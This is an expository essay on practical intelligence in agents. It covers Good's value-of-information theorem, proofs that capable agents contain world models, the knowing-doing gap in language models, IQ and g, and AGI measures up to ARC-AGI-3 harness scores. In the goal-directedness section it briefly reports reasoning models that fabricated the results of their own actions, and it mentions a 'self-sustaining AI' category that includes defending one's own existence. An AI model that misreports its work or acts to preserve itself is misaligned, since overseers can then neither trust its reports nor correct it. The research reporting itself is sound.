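An agent that looks can always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done without looking, so choosing the best action for each possible observation must be worth at least as much as not looking. It is worth more only if some observation would change the agent's choice, which is why the first commuter gains nothing from Ben.

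The theorem depends on several assumptions, and information can do harm when they fail:

- The information has to be free. Looking something up takes time, and the bet may be gone by then.
- The agent has to expect that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best action. A dieter who knows he will give in may be better off not finding out where the cake is.
- Looking must not change anything except the agent's beliefs. Two farmers might agree to insure each other against hail, but if a perfect forecast reaches them both before they sign, the farmer whose field is safe will back out.
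- The agent's choice must not be evidence about the facts. The player in Wells's game who follows the evidential rule pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light.

The theorem also calculates expected utility with the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent believes the glimpse is right 80% of the time, but it is right only 40% of the time. The agent then loses an average of 2 each time it accepts the bet after seeing red, so looking leaves it 1 worse off on average. Free information will always look worthwhile to an agent that meets Good's assumptions, but whether it helps depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs about its evidence are.

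### Must a competent agent know how its world works?

Good's theorem shows that knowledge is useful, but not that an agent needs it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from simple loops of sensing and acting. An agent built this way would not need a world model, which is an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions.

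Two theorems suggest that this can't work for agents that do well at many tasks. Both use regret, an agent's shortfall from the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, measure regret as lost expected utility. They consider an agent that observes some facts and makes a single decision, like a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms and names a disease. They ask what the agent must have learned if the environment can change in many ways, the agent knows what has changed, and its regret stays low.

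An agent can predict storms from a barometer if it knows that low readings and storms go together. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the low reading is no longer a sign of a storm. An agent that thought barometers caused storms would wrongly expect one. To keep its regret low after changes like this, an agent has to distinguish causes from effects, and knowing how often things occur together generally isn't enough to do that.

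Richens and Everitt recover the agent's causal model by finding where its decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for guessing correctly whether there will be a storm. We tell it that somebody will prevent any storm with probability *q*, and we raise *q* until the agent stops guessing "storm". If it stops when *q* reaches 1/3, the chance of a storm without interference, *p*, must satisfy (1 − 1/3) × *p* = 1/2, so *p* is 0.75.

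"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent has no regret after each of a broad set of changes to its environment, and after every random mixture of those changes, then an observer can work out from its choices a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent's regret is small, the model is approximate and may leave out weak causes. The paper also proves the converse: a nearly correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The observer has to know the agent's utility function, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The theorems hold for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced cases where a variable makes no difference to expected utility.

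The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. A diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has, but most actions change something. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) therefore study agents that change the world they move through. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent's goals are sequences of steps, or choices between such sequences. Its regret is now a failure rate *δ*, which means that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

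Suppose a sticky door opens with probability *p* each time a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose between two goals, which are to have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes or to have it open more than *r* times. Before pushing, the robot must step left if it chooses the first goal and right if it chooses the second. When *r* is 0, a good robot goes right, unless the door hardly ever opens. As we raise *r*, it switches to the left at some point. If a perfect robot switches when *r* reaches 7, then *p* must be between about 0.65 and 0.74.

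Longer sequences locate the probability more precisely. If *n* is the largest number of successive steps in the goals that the agent can handle, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover each probability with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

A perfect agent that can handle 51 steps reveals a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1, and one that can handle 5,001 steps reveals it to within 0.01. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent reveals the same probability to within 0.1 if it can handle 101 steps.

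In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Agents that escape the theorem

A gambler who gets one pull on one of two slot machines only needs to know which machine is more likely to pay. He makes the same choice whether their chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that this is true of any agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Even if such an agent acts perfectly, nobody can work out anything about the size of the probabilities from its policy.

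An agent with a single goal can also do without this knowledge, for a similar reason. A robot whose only goal is to get through the sticky door should keep pushing whether the door opens nine times in ten or one time in ten, so it doesn't need to know which. Even capable agents can know little about how likely rare events are, because the error in an estimate of a very small probability can be many times larger than the probability itself.

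The original theorem covers only agents that don't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals at the door always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the toss gives no information about the door. Cifuentes also strengthens the result by showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

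These theorems concern what an observer could work out from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the agent uses a world model to plan, or established what it "knows" in any deeper sense. An agent that only looked up the right action for every goal and every history in an enormous table would meet the conditions. Brooks could therefore still be right about what goes on inside an agent. But anyone building a broadly competent agent has to capture how the world behaves, because all that information has to end up in the agent's policy.

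The observer also has to know which goal the agent is pursuing each time, because this method infers the agent's world model from its policy and its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from a policy and a world model. If we don't know the losing chess player's goal, we can't use this method to find out what he knows about chess.

### Knowledge without a goal, and success without knowledge

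The theorems show that competence at many tasks requires knowledge, but a system can have knowledge without being competent. A commenter on the forum post *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* imagines a system that only observes the world and forms highly accurate beliefs about it, with neither the ability nor the desire to change anything. The commenter thinks we could well call such a system very intelligent, but that it would be odd to call it instrumentally rational. Some researchers regard agents as inherently unsafe and want to build "passive oracles" of roughly this kind instead.

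A system can make excellent predictions without any tendency to seek out evidence or protect its sources of information. Such a system could still be said to have a goal, that of holding accurate beliefs. It also acts, in a sense, whenever it answers a question, and in Legg and Hutter's framework it could earn a reward for each correct answer. But if it merely updates its beliefs as data arrives, the goal of accuracy describes what it is good at without explaining anything else it does.

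Knowledge may also be irrelevant to the goals an agent does have. A courier who has memorised the shoe size of every mayor in the country has more true beliefs than his colleagues, but he won't deliver more parcels than they do. He may deliver fewer if his memory is limited. The same commenter mentions weak-willed people, who may understand what would further their goals and still not do it.

An agent with enough power needs hardly any knowledge. The post describes an extreme case in which an agent directly controls every part of its environment and could impose the state it wants without perceiving anything first. The post concludes that competence depends on an agent's senses, limbs and computing power as well as its thinking, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the process that creates and improves an agent's models. Intelligence in this sense is much closer to epistemic ability than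 to practical intelligence.

### False beliefs that help

The philosopher John Danaher, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 9*, points out that Bostrom's definition depends on whether an agent gets what it wants, which may not require true beliefs. He compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection, which favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, does not guarantee that their beliefs will be true.

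In Plantinga's best-known example, a prehistoric man named Paul meets a tiger. Paul thinks it is friendly and wants to stroke it, but also believes the best way to stroke it is to run away. He survives because his mistakes cancel out, like the two minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror images. Danaher notes that Plantinga's argument is hotly contested, and that many people see good reasons for evolution to produce minds that form true beliefs. One such reason is that Paul's luck probably won't last, since he will also run away from a harmless kitten when he wants to stroke it.

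If Paul had a different pair of mistakes that cancelled out in every situation, he would behave exactly like someone with true beliefs and ordinary desires. The world-model theorems don't rule this out, because an observer could still recover an accurate model from Paul's policy even if he believed none of it.

A false belief can also help without a second mistake to cancel it, if the belief affects what happens. William James described a mountaineer who has to leap across a chasm and is more likely to make it if he is confident. Suppose his chance of success is 0.4 plus 0.4 times his confidence. If he is two-thirds confident, his chance is 0.4 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 2/3, so his belief is accurate. If he is completely certain, he overestimates his chance, but it rises to 80%.

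A belief can affect the result through other people's responses. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert gets a ride only if the driver can see that he will pay. If he falsely believes that the police arrest passengers who don't pay, he will sincerely intend to pay, and the driver will rescue him.

In both cases the belief does something besides guide the agent's actions. When beliefs matter only through the actions they lead to, an agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to gain by replacing accurate probabilities with inaccurate ones. For example, it may be wise to treat every rustle in the grass as a snake, but an agent can do this while believing most rustles are harmless. Similarly, the first commuter carries her umbrella when the chance of rain is only 10%.

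### Is believing well just a way of pursuing a goal?

If having true beliefs is a goal, epistemic ability might just be practical intelligence applied to that goal. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues against this in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), where he criticizes the view that believing rationally means believing in whatever way best serves one's epistemic goals.

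Kelly's main objection is that people don't have such a goal for every subject. Suppose a woman plans to see a film and wants *not* to know how it ends, but a friend blurts out the ending. She now has an excellent reason to believe the film ends that way, although the belief serves none of her goals and defeats one of them. Someone eager to hear the ending would have exactly the same reason to believe it. If reasons for belief came from goals, the two people should have different reasons. Reasons for action do depend on goals. The fact that a shop sells umbrellas is a reason to go there only for someone who wants an umbrella or something else that going there would bring about.

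A defender could reply that everyone has a general interest in true beliefs, because we can't tell in advance which facts will turn out to be useful. This is a good argument for making a habit of following the evidence, but it doesn't explain the film example. The woman knows that this fact is useless to her until she has seen the film, but it would still be irrational for her to doubt it.

The philosopher Adam Leite gave a better reply in 2007. He argues that Kelly fails to distinguish what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. Goals don't affect whether the friend's remark supports a belief about the ending, but they may still help determine whether the woman ought to form that belief.

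Leite's distinction protects the view that goals determine what people ought to believe, but even with that distinction, how well a belief fits the evidence doesn't depend on the believer's goals, whereas how good an action is always depends on the goal we judge it by. If a billionaire offered a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that the moon was hollow, acquiring the belief might be an excellent plan, but the offer wouldn't be evidence about the moon. A person who could form the belief at will would show practical intelligence by doing so, but would become slightly worse at knowing things.

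### Language models that know the better action

Some language models work out which action is best and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a game in which a model presses one of several coloured buttons on each of 50 turns. Each button gives a random reward that varies around its own average, and the model has to maximise its total.

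The upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard strategy for such games, presses untried buttons first. Once it has tried them all, it chooses the button with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus that shrinks the more often that button has been pressed. In one of the paper's examples, green has yielded 1.41, red 0.45 and blue −1.91, while yellow and orange are untried. The algorithm presses yellow next, whereas a greedy player, who considers only the buttons already tried, presses green.

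Schmied and colleagues had Google's Gemma2 27B write out the algorithm, calculate the values, and act on them in 64 games. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.) Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

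Much of the problem seems to be that the model tries too few buttons. When a simple rule forced it to try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the algorithm. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning also improved play in smaller Gemma2 models. The smallest one tried more buttons after this training, but still not enough.

The 2026 studies use other tests or other models, so it is hard to tell how much the gap has narrowed since then. *PaperGuide* (2026) comes closest to repeating the earlier test, with three buttons and the value scores supplied in the prompt. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024, chose the right button in 41.6% of the steps where its reasoning was correct. A version trained to read scientific papers efficiently did so in 50.3%. A model is more likely to choose the right button by chance when there are only three, so these figures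 don't show that either model does better than Gemma2 27B.

A model can correctly identify a source as unreliable and still rely on it. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), Qwen models had to judge whether a source was reporting the opposite of every result and, in a separate question, choose which of two new options would pay. Even when they had correctly answered that the source was lying, they followed its report more than 80% of the time.

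Reasoning before acting seems to help an agent act on what it knows. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it looked for a key, a door and a goal on a small grid. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by not taking the action that is best according to those beliefs and values. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it reasoned.

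These numbers depend on estimates of what the model valued. Those estimates predicted only 45% of its new choices after reasoning and 29% before, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Part of the gap may therefore come from misjudging what the model valued. The estimates of its beliefs could also miss whatever guides its actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses a similar worry by finding the same kind of gap when models state their beliefs outright. Okcu and colleagues likewise describe three cases in which their model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

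*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is the largest comparison of newer systems. It tested eighteen systems on nearly 20,000 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. For each situation, the systems had to choose the next action and, separately, report facts such as where the agent was, what it was carrying and whether its last action had worked.

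| System | Facts right, action wrong | All wrong actions | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.9% | 43.1% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.3% | 18.9% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.9% | 11.6% | 85% |

The best of these systems, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol, makes such errors less than half as often as the small Qwen model. But these errors make up a larger share of its mistakes than of the Qwen model's, because it almost never gets the facts wrong.

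In this test, unlike the one with the buttons, a model may know where it is and what it is carrying but still not know which action is best. Li and colleagues found that in realistic situations the missing information was often the next sub-goal rather than another fact, so they also built situations in which the facts they asked about determine the right action. Some models could read every fact and choose perfectly when given only the facts, but did 20 to 45 percentage points worse when they had to do both. A short program that combined the models' own answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

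*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned the right next step for a cancer patient but its final decision left it out. This happened in 3.1% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and up to 9.1% for other models. However, a model can mention a step without knowing that it is right, and Gemini's figure is low partly because it readily commits to some action, often the wrong one.

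*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that counting such failures doesn't show how much the agent loses through them. A courier who knows that a road is closed and drives down it anyway might lose two minutes or two hours. *STOCKTAKE* argues that measuring the loss requires comparing the agent with an ideal agent that has exactly the same information, since otherwise the result also includes losses caused by not knowing things.

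Some failures that look like a gap between knowing and doing happen because the agent is bad at working out which actions would achieve its aim. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied models choosing batches of experiments. Reasoning models that said they would explore unusual options didn't pick rarer or more novel ones than usual. The study concludes that they sincerely tried to explore but misjudged which options would do so. When a model had a tool that estimated how uncertain each option was, its choices began to match its stated intentions.

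## How does it differ from general intelligence?

General intelligence is competence across a broad range of cognitive tasks, usually with humans as the reference point. A program that only plays chess can be excellent at furthering its one goal yet have almost no general intelligence. A person can do well on every kind of mental test and still be bad at getting what they want, perhaps because they rarely apply their abilities to it. Müller and Cannon criticize arguments about AI risk for switching between these two senses of "intelligence".

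### What intelligence tests measure

In the early twentieth century, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test to distinguish children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems. Around the same time, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He explained this by proposing a single factor of general intelligence, which psychologists call *g* (Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*).

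Psychologists calculate *g* from the correlations between tests. Suppose scores on a vocabulary test have a correlation of 0.56 with scores on a block puzzle and 0.40 with scores on a memory test, and the puzzle and memory scores have a correlation of 0.35. A single factor can account for all three numbers if it has a correlation of 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with the puzzle and 0.5 with memory, because multiplying these in pairs gives 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Vocabulary is then the best indicator of *g* among the three tests.

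This doesn't prove that *g* is a single ability in the mind. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, pointed out that the same pattern can arise from many small, unrelated abilities. If there are 100 of these and each test draws on a random 50, any two tests will share about 25 and have a correlation of about 0.5. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so we could calculate a general factor of fitness, but that wouldn't mean a very fit person could handle any physical task, such as surviving on Venus.

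*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of most current IQ tests. The theory has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. An IQ score combines results on a range of these abilities and converts them into a position in a population. By convention the average is 100, and a score of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of people of the same age.

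A score for how well an agent furthers a goal doesn't depend on how it compares with others. If every courier in a city became twice as good, each would deliver more parcels, though their ranks would stay the same. If all people had exactly the same abilities, their test scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations from which to calculate *g*, but they could still be good or bad at achieving things.

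One can also look for a common factor among machines, but it may have a different cause. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that many abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computation used to train them. A system that does well on one test may therefore do well on another because its developers used more computation to train it.

### Sternberg's "practical intelligence"

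Sternberg uses "practical intelligence" to mean skill at everyday problems, above all the use of tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience without being taught. A new manager, for example, may have to learn for herself when to bring a problem to her boss. Sternberg and his colleagues tested this knowledge by describing situations at work, asking people to rate possible responses, and comparing their ratings with experts' judgements. They reported that the scores helped predict success at work and correlated little with IQ. In a study of children in rural Kenya, those who knew more about herbal medicines tended to do worse on tests of academic ability.

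Linda Gottfredson reviewed this evidence in 2003 and rejected the claim that practical intelligence is a general ability separate from *g* and at least as good at predicting success. She argued that Sternberg and his colleagues had overlooked a large body of research on how well IQ predicts performance at work. Results from managers also need to be interpreted with caution, because schools and employers have usually selected them over many years. Their IQs therefore vary less than other people's, and this alone weakens the correlation between IQ and anything else.

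The dispute has little bearing on practical intelligence in the sense used in agent foundations. Tacit knowledge and a high IQ are two of many things that can help an agent choose well. A machine with neither could still have practical intelligence if it chose actions likely to further its goal.

### How well, and over how many tasks?

General intelligence depends on both how well an agent furthers a goal in one environment and how many environments and goals it can do this for. Deep Blue plays chess well but scores low on measures of universal intelligence because it can do little else.

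Skill at pursuing one goal can also fail to carry over to another goal in the same environment. Chollet cites experiments on a puzzle in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points. When there are only a few points, people quickly find routes that are close to the best possible. But when asked to find the *longest* route through the same points, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

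Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure the generality of language models instead of their intelligence. They say that tests of intelligence usually rest on three assumptions:

- *Generality*: a good system does well on a wide range of tasks.
- *Stability*: there is a fixed set of tasks that can represent intelligence.
- *Realism*: success at these tasks comes from a real underlying trait.

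They want to keep only the first. Part of their evidence is that a model can do better than another on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to test intelligence, without doing better on LMArena, where people choose which of two answers they prefer. This is a reason to doubt that ARC scores predict usefulness, but popularity with users doesn't directly measure competence either.

Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to improve the average result over all three sports, and her robot succeeds. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but no such trait can meet the sports' conflicting demands. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in an underlying trait. It is weaker as an argument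 that no trait exists, because their formal definition allows the trait to be a list of numbers, such as one for each sport.

At its simplest, generality in this sense is average performance over all tasks, weighted by how often each one comes up. Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and calculate how widely a system's successes are spread. If *ψ*(*h*) is the rate of success at difficulty *h*, and *m* is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at, then

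*spread* = √( ∫ (*h* − *m*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h* )

*generality* = 1 / *spread*

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The formula gives these results for four imaginary systems:

| What the system solves | Average success | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 5 | 50% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Everything from 5 to 10 | 50% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 50% | 6.5 | 0.15 |
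| Everything | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

The formula doesn't distinguish a system that fails only at easy tasks from one that fails only at hard tasks, even though we looked beyond the average to make that distinction. It also gives the lowest generality to a system that can do everything. A better formula would measure how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. A system that solves every task up to its limit would then count as fully general up to that limit, which we would report separately.

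These flaws don't undermine the broader case for measuring performance over many tasks, which needs no theory of what intelligence is. But someone has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one. Dhar and colleagues require a "diverse and representative sample", but people can disagree about what is representative, much as they disagree about which reference machine to use for universal intelligence.

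### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, rather than skill itself. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so when a person plays well, we can infer that they are good at learning. We can't infer this about a machine, because its developers can give it skill by building in their own knowledge or by having it practice an enormous amount.

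He gives the example of a program that stores a list of situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With enough examples, this program could play any video game well, but it would have learned almost nothing that carried over to another game. A more realistic case is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

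In outline, each task adds the following amount to a system's intelligence:

*value of the task* × *skill* × *generalisation difficulty* / (*priors* + *experience*)

Chollet averages this over all the tasks in some range and over the different courses that training could take. He measures the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as shares of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of this program that the system already contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share still missing when we combine the untrained system with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

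Suppose two couriers learn to deliver in a new city and end up equally skilled. Each starts with priors of 0.2, and the difficulty is 0.6 for both, but one needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.6. With value and skill set to 1, the results are:

*quick learner* = 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5

*slow learner* = 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75

After training, both deliver parcels in this city equally well. Legg and Hutter's measure would still favour the quick learner somewhat, because a slow learner misses rewards while learning. But it would also favour a courier who grew up in the city and delivered well from the first day, whereas Chollet's formula would divide that courier's score by everything he already knew. Practical intelligence concerns how good an agent's choices are, while Chollet also considers how the agent came to make them.

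A task that requires no adaptation adds nothing to the score, however well a system performs it. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game gets no credit, because it never faces anything its programmer couldn't have foreseen.

To handle situations it hasn't met before, an agent may need to store more information than its past data seems to require. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line, where −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one gets this right. This doesn't contradict Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, because they apply it to descriptions of the world, not to the agent's own program.

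The two approaches conflict over which tasks to count. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligence and would give value only to tasks that matter to humans. He argues that human abilities are broad but still specialised, since people are good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three and almost helpless in four. He doesn't claim that his definition is the one true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence means only that.

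An account of learning also has to specify the learner's goal. Chollet assumes that the system's goal is to produce programs that perform the task well, and says he doesn't try to model why it would have that goal.

### Intelligence as a profile of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt the tests that psychologists use on people and give each of ten broad abilities 10% of the total, so that a system with 100% counts as AGI. These were the scores of two OpenAI models:

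| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The part of this list closest to practical intelligence is planning, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal". It accounts for 1% of the total, the same as recognising and keeping a musical rhythm. One sample planning problem is to arrange a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, given which cities have direct flights and when the traveller has to meet a friend. GPT-5 got the full 1% for planning, but this is little evidence that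 it could run a business. A deaf engineer would lose most of the 10% for hearing, though she might be as good as anyone at achieving her goals.

Other abilities on the list also help an agent achieve its goals, but someone could have all of them and not use them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, observes that this one leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues put the ability to operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend one's existence in a separate category, "self-sustaining AI", which they think could arrive before or after AGI.

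The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for storing memories still gets 9 points from these two abilities. He doubts that a system that can't retain anything new could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% could be severely limited by amnesia, and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead proposes a total that reflects how evenly a system does across the abilities. An extreme version would multiply the ten scores together, so a single zero, like GPT-5's for storing memories, would make the total zero.

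A workaround doesn't remove the weakness in a model's profile, but using one can be a sign of practical intelligence. Developers often make up for a model's inability to store memories by letting it reread a very long record of its work, or for its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. A forgetful courier who writes every address in a notebook still has a poor memory, but he has found a good way to further his goal, and on an ordinary day he delivers as many parcels as anyone. The notebook may not be enough for a job that takes weeks.

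### Having an ability and using it

An agent may have every ability that a task requires and still do badly because it doesn't fully use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this. By "goal-directedness" they mean an agent's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. (MacDermott and colleagues used the same word for how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour.) Their formula compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, taking random choices as the zero point:

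*goal-directedness* = (*actual result* − *random result*) / (*result with full use of abilities* − *random result*)

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose one model could build towers of 17 cm on average if it used all its skill, but actually averages 16.5 cm, while a less able model could average 16 cm and does. The results are:

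*abler model* = (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75

*less able model* = (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1

The less able model is fully goal-directed, but the more able model builds taller towers. If we rate them by how well they further the goal, the more able model scores higher, even though it doesn't use its full ability.

The model can only determine a block's height by measuring it, and the measurements are noisy. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 readings is typically off by only 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could estimate heights by giving it a separate task where the only goal was to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers with errors of the size the model had made, to calculate the result it should get if it used this ability fully.

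The researchers also had models divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and then build such towers while some actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work. A final task combined all of this with measuring. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

No model appeared fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block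 could be.

Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

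A low score has other possible explanations. A model might be able to do every step but lack the planning ability to combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks all of them needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A model might also be pursuing another goal. If its developers trained it to give short answers and finish promptly, measuring a block 20 times would conflict with that training. The score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score could still be pursuing another goal very well.

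All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the tests covered only one simulated world. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but had to leave them out because these models often made up the results of their own actions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) continues this work. It starts from the same difficulty, that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and also examines the model's internal activity. The study used probes, simple programs that try to read information from that activity, to test whether the activity contained information relevant to the goal. In the behavioural tests, the agent coped well when the task changed without becoming harder, and when it had to achieve one thing as a means to another. Irrelevant objects that looked like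 goals could distract it.

### Where the agent ends

In March 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI tests based on Chollet's ideas, released a test made up of unfamiliar games. Players are not told the rules or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, they have to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal, and plan. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with humans, so a player who finishes a game by trying everything gets little credit.

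Counting actions is close to Chollet's idea of efficient learning, but it covers only part of his formula, because it measures how much experience a player needs within the game and not the player's prior knowledge. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of prior knowledge by using games that require only very basic notions, such as that of an object, but a model trained on vast amounts of text and code may still start with more knowledge than a human. The test also differs from a pure test of practical intelligence because players have to discover the goal.

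In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves, and controls what it can remember from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different settings of how much the model reasons:

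| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also corrects a comparison, published by TNW and many other outlets, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

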